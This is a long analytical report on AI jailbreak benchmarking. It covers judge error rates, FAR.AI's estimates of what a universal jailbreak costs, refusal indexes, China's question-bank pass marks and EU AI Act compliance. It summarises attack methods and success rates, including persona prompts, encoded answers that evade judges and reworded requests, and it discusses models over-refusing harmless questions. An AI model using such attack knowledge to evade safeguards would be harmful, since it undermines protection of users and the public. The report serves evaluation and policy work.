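On a test set of 921 items combined with the attack techniques, the judge in version 0.5 missed 17.1% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. Goel and colleagues say the judge isn't accurate enough for a full release, but they consider the results stable enough to grade models.

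Using one judge for both halves of the test removes its errors from the comparison only if it makes them equally often in both, which can't have happened here. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe answers, and flags a larger share of unsafe ones, would flag at least 29.7% of all answers. It flagged only 20.1% of answers to the ordinary prompts, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers there.

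If the published error rates do apply to the answers under attack, the formula for judging errors gives:

39.9% = 82.9% × true unsafe share + 29.7% × (1 − true unsafe share)

The true unsafe share is then about 19%, slightly below the judge's figure of 20.1% for ordinary prompts, so judging errors could in principle explain the whole average gap. That is an extreme reading, because the 921 items may have been harder to judge than typical answers, and the judge probably also flagged some safe answers to ordinary prompts. Other studies with better judges have found large effects from attacks, so attacks probably do raise the unsafe share, but the size of the increase, 19.8 points, is much less certain.

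MLCommons published version 0.7 in February 2026 without scores. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody had yet measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack. A judge can be accurate on average and still consistently misclassify responses to one kind. For example, it might label harmful answers safe if an attack leads the model to answer in a code the judge can't decode. The researchers argue that publishing a ranking at that stage could have misled people about which models were robust. MLCommons therefore describes version 0.7 as a method, not a benchmark release.

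The new method is mainly a way to choose attacks. Version 0.5 grouped its tactics under loose descriptive labels, so if the gap shrank from one year to the next, the models might have improved or the testers might have picked weaker attacks. Version 0.7 sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model and puts each prompt in exactly one category, so testers can sample from every category and auditors can see what is missing. The list comes from research papers and practitioners' collections from 2015 to 2025. Testers can also add a new attack quickly if it gets wide press coverage or spreads among practitioners. This keeps the list current, though well-known attacks aren't necessarily common.

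The stricter method covers a narrower range of behaviour. It excludes multi-turn attacks, attacks in other languages and attacks that rely mainly on social engineering (manipulating someone's trust). Version 0.5 had included translated prompts. The new scope largely leaves out patient users who invent a respectable purpose and adapt to the model's answers, as the GAO's investigators did.

In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons promised version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge, more languages and public rankings. The version 1.0 document still covers only single messages.

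### The cost of finding a reusable attack

An attacker needs only one attack that works reliably. Suppose that testers try 1,000 attacks on two models and get an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% on both. On model A, every attack works on 5% of requests. On model B, 50 of the attacks work on every request and the other 950 never work. An attacker who tries these attacks at random on model B will find a reliable one after about 20 tries on average, and can then reuse it for any request. Model A has the same ASR, but none of the attacks works on it reliably.

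FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates this cost. Timm and colleagues call an attack a universal jailbreak if it gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half of the 360 requests are plainly harmful. The other half are technical questions that don't state a harmful purpose but that outside experts judged to have little or no legitimate use. Because of these technical questions, the set relies less on triggering cues than AdvBench does.

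The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so they tested a random sample of 1,000 combinations. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If at least half succeeded, they tried it on another 24, and they tried the attacks that passed again on all 72.

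| Model | Plain requests answered, out of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The plain requests had ten tries each, so even repeated direct prompts barely separated Gemini from the two strongest models.

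Each dollar figure is the cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies total bills of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The figures also assume an attacker who chooses attacks at random. Only 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. Someone who knows which techniques tend to work would probably pay far less than $58 or $278.

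FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), slightly overstates the result for Grok. It reports that $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that works in at least one area, and the random search found none that worked on Grok in biology.

Timm and colleagues also made a more detailed estimate for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. This attacker tries each attack on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first success:

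expected cost ≈ price per attempt × number of attacks tried × attempts per attack

The estimate also gives less weight to near-copies, because ten versions of the same trick give an attacker fewer separate ways in than ten unrelated tricks do.

This method puts the cost of a universal jailbreak in one of the four areas other than biology at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Skipping the quick first check would raise the cost to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption the researchers tried, but the order of the areas changed. Hacking was Grok's cheapest area by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the detailed estimate, at $206. The estimates are therefore better for comparing models than for determining the exact price of a jailbreak.

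The researchers give a lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks, so by the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of such combinations are universal. An attacker would expect to try more than 300 before finding one. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the random search alone can't rule out a large number of working attacks. The failure of all 500 expert attacks is better evidence that the easy ones don't work. The bound is also $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it mostly reflects the size of the search and is little help in comparing the stronger models.

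### What the cost leaves out

The random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for the newer models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the grading method missed many successful attacks. An answer counted as harmful only if it passed three LLM judgements, for compliance, relevance and specific harmful detail. FAR.AI's red team checked 600 answers and found that this method wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, rising to a third in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would be expected to score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Some such attacks could still reach 75% because misses aren't spread evenly, and the expert did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

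Better filters may also explain why Gemini resisted attacks in biology. Without any attack, each of the four companies' services blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model could answer. In most other areas, Gemini's service blocked none. If filters are the reason, Google could probably reduce Gemini's failures in those areas by extending the filters to cover them. That fits Timm and colleagues' main recommendation to use several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses.

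The judges' overall agreement with people, 89.0%, is also slightly inflated. The team rechecked the human labels only where they had disagreed with the judges, which could raise the agreement but not lower it. Before the recheck, it was 86%. The reviewers didn't know the judges' verdicts, so the corrections are probably fair. None of the judges tested whether the harmful instructions were accurate.

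Cost has its own weaknesses as a measure of safety. It applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and it leaves out the attacker's time and the chance that a company suspends an account after receiving hundreds of requests about weapons. If a company halved the price of using its model, the model would also look half as hard to break, even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

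An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. The GAO's investigators wanted one plan from each chatbot and got it through conversation. FAR.AI's attacks are all static, even those that include a fixed follow-up message. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test is deliberately not as hard as it could be and leaves out adaptive attacks. FAR.AI treats the leaderboard as a minimum standard, so failing it indicates a clear problem, but a model can pass and still be vulnerable.

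### Giving credit for harmless answers

Neither FAR.AI nor MLCommons lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests. In FAR.AI's test, Anthropic's service blocked every one of the 360 plain requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model could answer. Blocking them was right, but the test doesn't measure how many harmless questions about chemistry or computer security the same filter would block.

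Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched an index on 1 December 2026 that counts both kinds of error. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes its five parts. Four are adapted from public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. The launch chart covers 56 models.

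The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. Suppose that refusals get two-thirds of the weight in an ordinary average:

score = 2/3 × harmful requests refused + 1/3 × harmless requests answered

Of the four made-up models in the earlier example, the discerning one would score 96.3 and the cautious one 88.7, the reverse of their order on a test that uses only harmful prompts. The model that refuses everything would still score 66.7, twice as much as the one that answers everything. Both would score zero with a harmonic mean, a type of average that is zero when either part is zero. The choice of formula can therefore matter almost as much as the models' answers, so buyers should look at the two rates separately. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the FORTRESS test makes this easy by ranking models by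 the risk of harmful answers and showing the rate of unnecessary refusals next to it.

Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. These limits make the scoring more reliable but exclude dual-use requests, such as the question about opening a lock. A good score shows that a model can tell clearly harmful requests from clearly harmless ones, but a hospital or a security company would need to know more.

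The company tests closed models through their makers' own services, with whatever filters those have, and runs open models on its own computers without safety filters. This is reasonable for estimating what a determined attacker could do, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But it means that differences in filtering partly affect any comparison between open and closed models. A business that runs an open model behind good filters may be safer than the model's score suggests.

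The same caution may apply to other rankings. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst on what appears to be Gray Swan's new tracker of how models behave as agents.

Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a list of risks that it drew up with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both release their own models. Their involvement probably matters little while the index covers only harms that nobody defends. It could matter more once Artificial Analysis adds bias and deception, as planned, because the definitions could favour some developers over others.

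### Public and private tests

Anyone can repeat a test made of public, fixed attacks, so results from different years or laboratories are easy to compare. But developers can train their models to refuse those exact prompts. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have already blocked the well-known versions.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and gets its attacks from public contests. Its tests for chemical and biological weapons include both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported these success rates for a single attempt:

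| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These models are newer than any in FAR.AI's report, and the rates would be higher for an attacker who kept trying.

Private tests are harder to criticise, which is a drawback. Researchers could count the near-copies and triggering cues in AdvBench only because the prompts were public. A private set with 24 versions of one request about bombs might produce impressive-looking scores for years because outsiders couldn't see the repetition. Outsiders also can't rerun the judge on the answers to see how often it was wrong.

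Conflicts of interest are harder to rule out too. A December 2026 update to Gray Swan's tracker lists a result for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is the company's own defence, and human attackers often broke an earlier version of it. Gray Swan publishes a policy on independence, but customers still have to trust the company to mark its own product fairly on questions they can't see.

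A private prompt set also becomes a little less private each time someone uses it to test a closed model, unless the company that runs the model agrees not to keep the prompts. The tester has to send the prompts to that company, which could record them.

MLCommons mixed the two approaches in version 0.5. The original prompts were public, but Goel and colleagues withheld the attacks and the names of the papers they came from, so the public couldn't repeat the test. They described the attacks privately to the models' developers, who learned enough to prepare for the next test. For later versions, Maple and colleagues recommend giving auditors controlled access to the materials.

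FAR.AI already does something similar. It published a redacted report and offers the full version to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers on request. The companies saw the full report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. If their scores improve on the same attacks, testers will need new attacks to find out whether the models are safer in general.

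Keeping part of a test public and part private can help detect training on the test. AILuminate and FORTRESS both have public and private prompts. If a model gave unsafe answers to 2% of the public prompts and 9% of the private ones, and the two sets were equally difficult, the obvious explanation would be that its developer had trained on the public prompts. Outsiders can also check the public prompts for repetition and bad labels, but they have to trust that the private ones are similar.

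Adaptive attacks have no fixed list of prompts for a model to memorise. In 2025, researchers found that attackers who adjusted to a defence could often beat defences that had resisted fixed attacks. But the results of adaptive testing depend on how skilled the attackers are and how long they try. If the success rate in Gray Swan's next contest is lower than in the last one, the models may be safer or the participants may be worse at breaking them.

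As a possible compromise, an inexpensive, repeatable random search like FAR.AI's may show where a skilled attacker would succeed. For Grok and Gemini, random attacks and the expert's attacks worked best in almost the same areas (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and area). This evidence comes from two weakly defended models and one expert, whose attacks were also static, so the pattern may not hold for adaptive attacks or better-defended models.

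Testers could take this further by publishing their method and drawing new random combinations for every test. There are more than 100 million combinations, so a developer couldn't memorise them all and would have to defend against the underlying techniques. Outsiders could check the method and repeat it with their own sample. But publishing the complete method would also give attackers the toolkit that FAR.AI's cost estimates assume they have.

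## China's required question banks

To offer a chatbot to the public in China, a company has to write banks of test questions, test the chatbot on them, and send the regulator the questions and results. Official texts set the required number of questions and the passing score. But a pass is weak evidence of how the chatbot handles disguised requests, because the company chooses the questions and none of them has to be disguised.

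### Three banks and their pass marks

The figures come from two texts. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a technical document from China's committee for cybersecurity standards. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), builds on it and took effect on 1 November 2025. (SAMR is the State Administration for Market Regulation, one of the two agencies that issued it.)

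Both texts list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which range from inciting subversion to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Both texts also give the same minimum figures for three banks:

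| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions sampled for the test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | no more than 5% refused |

The content bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other risks. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides what the other 870 questions are about. The questions that the model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health. Companies should update the two banks of risky questions at least once a month, but neither text specifies how many questions have to change.

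Because of the 5% limit, a model can't pass by refusing everything, as it could on AILuminate. The 90% mark is less demanding than it sounds, because it allows 100 times as many unsafe answers as AILuminate's Excellent grade, though the two tests use different questions. It is also an average over the whole bank, with no separate mark for each risk. In a bank of 2,000, four risks with 50 questions each make up 10%, so a model could fail every question on terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and false information and still pass.

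Chance matters more in the refusal test because the sample is smaller. A model that refuses 93% of all the risky questions would refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 about one time in ten.

### How the results reach the regulator

Under the 2024 text, a company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report. A company that falls short of a requirement can argue that another measure works just as well, or explain how it plans to meet the requirement later.

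The report is part of a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The filing's legal basis is Article 17 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the process, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The company attaches its test questions and gives the authorities user accounts so they can try the model before launch. Officials, or agencies working for them, may test the model several times and send it back for more training until they are satisfied.

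Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence or just a registration. One of the lawyers said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many models it has delayed or why. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* gives the CAC's count as 988 services by 30 June 2026.

The regulator's own tests could be much harder than the company's. Bit Wise found no official account of what they contain, but everyone interviewed expected the tests to focus on controlling content.

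### What the rules say about disguised questions

Neither text requires indirect, adversarial or multi-turn questions in any of the banks. Under both, companies are to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that "obviously" invite illegal content, and to answer all others. Those criteria for refusal describe direct prompts fairly well. A harmful answer to a disguised question would count against the 90% mark only if the company had chosen to include the question.

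The 2025 standard comes closest to requiring harder questions in its section on training. One safety measure it suggests there is building a bank of questions that can get risky answers from the particular model being trained. If that model already refuses direct prompts, most of the questions would have to be indirect. But the measure is optional and has no pass mark.

The 2025 standard also adds adversarial attacks to the malicious inputs that companies must monitor. An assessor checks that the company has a way to detect attacks and keeps logs, but nobody has to measure how often the attacks succeed.

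The newer text is looser about repeated attempts. In 2024, companies had to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day. Companies now set the number themselves. A low limit can leave an attacker fewer attempts, but companies detect these users with tools such as keyword lists and classifiers, which a reworded request may not set off.

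The banks must now also cover every language and medium the service supports, which could make a real difference. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the attack success rate (ASR) against two DeepSeek models was 21.7 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese, mostly because of the reasoning model R1.

The legal status of the numbers is a little confusing. In 2024, the pass marks were requirements, while the sizes of the banks and the monthly updates were recommendations that couldn't affect the overall verdict. The 2025 standard uses firmer wording for most of these figures but puts them in an appendix marked "for reference". Only the 90% mark also appears in the main text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the whole standard as recommended, while *Boiling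 the Frog* (2026), which presents a multi-turn test for AI agents, says that providers must satisfy it. Whether the standard is formally binding probably matters little to a company that can't launch until the regulator accepts its filing.

### The same harms under attack

Several Chinese research groups have tested models on the standard's own risks, both with and without jailbreaks. Ying and colleagues wrote 100 questions for each of the 31 risks. They then combined 1,000 of the questions, from ten political and discrimination risks, with common jailbreak methods. For seven Chinese models, the average ASRs were:

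| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Doubao | 18.9% | 22.3% |
| Moonshot | 6.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 3.6% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 87.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 26.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 99.1% |

(The DeepSeek figures are for questions in Chinese. The averages for plain questions leave out the two risks for sensitive services, which need expert judges.)

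If the 90% mark applied to these plain questions, DeepSeek-V3 would narrowly pass, but with jailbreaks it would fail almost completely. Hunyuan and Qwen-Max scored nearly the same on plain questions but differed by more than 50 points with jailbreaks. Both could therefore pass the required test comfortably, and their results wouldn't show that one was far easier to break.

*JailBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), an older study, found that Chinese models' advantage on plain questions could disappear under attack. It combined 540 questions on the standard's categories of harm with 20 jailbreaks and tested 13 models. On plain questions, the five Chinese models had an average ASR of 0.9%, compared with 4.6% for the eight foreign ones. With jailbreaks, the averages were 61.3% and 57.5%. The researchers picked the jailbreaks for their effectiveness, so the jailbreak rates reflect strong attacks.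 The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, found that newer Chinese models did much better. When they told the models to adopt a dangerous persona and not to refuse, the share of acceptable answers fell from 97.0% to 90.6% for Chinese models and from 88.6% to 61.4% for foreign ones. The Chinese models' average stayed just above the official pass mark.

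The attack may have been too obvious to be a hard test. With the persona alone, Chinese models refused more often than before, and their share of acceptable answers rose to 98.8%. Developers could also have trained on most of the study's questions, which came from a public set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Both institutions helped draft the standard. Even so, the results suggest that Chinese models have become more resistant to simple jailbreaks on the subjects their regulator cares about.

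### American tests and different harms

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI added a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement was openly political, with the US commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates". But Ying and colleagues, who work in China and Singapore, had already found similar weaknesses, and DeepSeek's models also did badly on the poems.

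TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested downloaded models, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results. The Chinese test is similar in this respect, because its 90% mark also applies to what the model itself produces, before any further processing.

FAR.AI later tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, through DeepSeek's official service for developers. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model blocked every direct request about weapons of mass harm, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three simple attacks then succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One was a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model and used unchanged.

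At least one other Chinese model does better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. It was weaker when the harmful purpose was less explicit, and refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, which probably explains part of the difference.

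These failures might not count under the Chinese standard, because its 31 risks don't explicitly include cyberattacks or biological weapons. The 2024 text included warnings to companies about malware and biological and chemical weapons, but in a general chapter with no questions or pass marks. The 2025 standard has no such chapter. An assessor might still count some of these answers as failures under headings such as terrorism or content that other laws prohibit.

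The same answer could sometimes pass one country's test and fail the other's. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Under the Chinese standard, an answer that contradicts those narratives could count as harming the national image. A low score on CAISI's evaluation is therefore poor evidence that a model would fail the Chinese test. Passing the Chinese test is also weak evidence about whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

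### For and against fixed pass marks

With a fixed threshold, a company can check whether it meets it before filing, and a regulator can cite a number when asking for changes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* takes the figures as a sign that Chinese regulators are willing to impose measurable requirements on AI.

At a minute per answer, one person could mark all 1,600 sampled answers in less than four working days. That makes the test practical for the hundreds of companies that have to file, including small ones that could never pay for a contest like Gray Swan's. The limit on refusals also protects users in a way that many research benchmarks don't.

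The main argument against such thresholds is that companies can prepare for a test whose form they know. Under China's rules, companies also write the questions. The 2025 standard encourages them to improve their models with test questions, and its rules for the assessment banks don't require them to keep those questions out of training. A model could learn to refuse the questions in its bank but still fail to refuse requests with the same aims in different words, as models did in *Intent Laundering*.

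*CHiSafetyBench* (2024), an outside test, suggests that scores can be much lower on unfamiliar questions. The best Chinese model it tested refused about 70% of the risky questions, far below the required 95%. The researchers may have chosen harder or more ambiguous questions than a company would, but that is also a reason not to let the company choose.

Adding disguised questions wouldn't be enough if a single average still decided the result. If 10% of a company's content bank were disguised questions, a model that failed all of them and no others would score 90% and pass.

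Applying the 10% limit also requires accurate marking. In the study by Cui and colleagues, a single LLM judge caught only 59% of the violations that legal experts identified, and its other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of acceptable answers. At those rates, a model that gave unsafe answers to 13% of questions would appear just under the limit. The standard guards against this by requiring a manual check as well as an automatic one. Automatic marking can also improve, since three judges with expert feedback caught 95.5% of the violations.

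CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published English translations of both texts, doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard because Chinese companies compete intensely and release models quickly. Many of those companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, also helped draft the standard. They know what is practical but have little reason to ask for tests their own models might fail.

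The CAC could keep the 90% threshold but make the test less predictable by drawing some questions from its own hidden bank. It could also set a separate threshold for disguised requests. Its pre-launch tests may already include something similar, but without published questions or results, outsiders can't give a company credit for passing them.

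## Benchmark scores as evidence under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets out in general terms what companies must test for and leaves the details to technical standards and a voluntary code. Unlike China's rules, it has no question banks or pass marks. A benchmark could therefore become accepted evidence of compliance even though no legislator chose it. How much its score would count depends on whether the company is selling a high-risk AI system or a general-purpose model, because the Act has separate testing rules for each.

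### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

High-risk AI systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants, or to perform a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling one, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets legal requirements.

General-purpose AI models with systemic risk are the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must evaluate them and reduce the risks, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. The models don't go through a conformity assessment.

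The main testing rule for high-risk systems is *Article 9*, in the European Commission's current edition. Providers must manage risks for as long as the system is in use, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Providers must therefore decide what counts as passing before they see the results, but the Act doesn't set the threshold.

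Under *Article 15*, in the same Commission edition, high-risk systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. The attacks it lists include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Jailbreaks fit the Article's wording a little awkwardly, because a person who talks a chatbot into something harmful is often an authorised user. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, analyse this general kind of mismatch between the Act's terms and those of machine learning research. They hope to inform the standards and benchmarks that will put the rules into practice.

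Article 15 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". But the benchmarks that a high-risk system needs may have little to do with refusing harmful requests. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV that tells the ranking software to put it first. AILuminate doesn't test for this, so a perfect AILuminate score would be almost no evidence about the risk. An injection benchmark such as AgentDojo would come closer to testing it.

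Refusal benchmarks are more relevant to general-purpose models. *Article 55*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". *Recital 114*, in the Commission's edition, explains that providers should do this before a model's first release, through internal or independent outside testing. (Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't create duties of their own.)

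The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which adds detail to the Act, covers four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Its safety chapter lists benchmarks as one way to evaluate a model, alongside red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Under the chapter, companies should also bring in independent evaluators in many cases.

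| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main testing rules | Articles 9 and 15 | Article 55 |
| Conformity assessment | Yes, often by the provider itself | No |
| Rules apply from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Detailed guidance | Harmonised standards, still in preparation | Code of Practice, voluntary |
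| Does following the guidance create a presumption of conformity? | Yes, once the Official Journal cites the standard | No |

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays to the standards that were supposed to explain how companies should comply.

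Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Therefore, no company currently has to prove that a high-risk system meets Articles 9 and 15.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Both dates come from the original Article 113, and the Omnibus did not change them.

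With some exceptions, the Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. This would normally include a chatbot from the company that trained its model. The Office can demand access to these systems, inspect the company's premises, hire outside experts and order the company to keep data. It can also impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. But until the high-risk rules apply, the Office has few testing rules to enforce against these systems.

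One important exception is the Act's ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as other systems if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it reliably.

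According to a recital, adequate safeguards have to withstand foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical modification. Many jailbreaks fit that description. A list of direct prompts can't show whether a provider meets this test, because it includes no attempts to get around the safeguards. A tester would need to reword requests, repeat attempts, and show that any success was not due to chance. Most of the benchmarks in the earlier sections are also no use here because they test text, not images.

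A joint committee set up in 2021 by two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including robustness and cybersecurity. It expected the organisations to publish the first ones in 2026 and would then check them against the Act. In July 2026, the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed. Because these standards are for high-risk systems, they wouldn't settle how to test a general-purpose model.

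Neither the articles on testing nor the Omnibus names a benchmark, and the Commission's list of requests gives only subject areas. It is unclear whether any draft standard names one. No weak benchmark is therefore known to have gained legal force, though the risk should be guarded against.

### How a weak test could gain legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, according to a document from the European Ombudsman. These are European technical standards. Once they are cited in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow them have a presumption of conformity with the law.

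Suppose the committee working on robustness wants a test that any company can run. It chooses 1,200 public prompts, nearly all of them direct, and allows unsafe answers to up to 1% of them. The Commission accepts the standard and cites it in the Official Journal. The law then presumes that a system is robust enough if it passes the test and its provider follows the rest of the standard.

As the Commission explains, the presumption puts the burden of disproving conformity on the authorities. A provider therefore doesn't have to explain why passing a test of direct prompts shows that its system resists attack. An authority that suspected a weakness to reworded requests would probably have to test for it, and then persuade a court that its own test mattered more than the official one.

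Following a standard can also determine whether anyone outside the company checks the system. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition, providers of most of the sensitive systems in Annex III do their own assessments. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify its own quality management and examine its own technical documents. For these systems, the standard may be the main outside influence on how the provider tests.

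Biometric systems, such as those for recognising faces, must normally be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to assess products. But a provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards can assess itself instead. The Omnibus keeps a similar option for some regulated products, if the standards the provider applied cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A weak standard could therefore make a system's safety harder to challenge and let the provider avoid an independent assessment that might have found the problem.

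The Act has some protections against this. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to *Article 40*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Each standard cited in the Official Journal will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. If the annex lists a set of direct prompts as covering resistance to attack in general, providers will have a strong argument that passing is enough. If it lists the set as covering only openly harmful requests, providers will still have to prove that they meet the rest of the requirement. For a regulator, the annex's wording on this point could matter more than the choice of benchmark. The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, in which case the presumption doesn't extend to the restricted part.

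The same mistake could also enter the law through the Commission, without CEN and CENELEC. If suitable standards don't arrive, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and systems that meet them also get a presumption of conformity under Article 41 (as reproduced by Springlex, 2024).

A standard that listed particular attacks would probably be out of date by the time it had legal effect, even if its test was good when written. The joint committee began work in 2021, and its first standards were still pending five years later. In that time, researchers found that prompts written as poems, bureaucratic documents and theological debates could all get past safety training.

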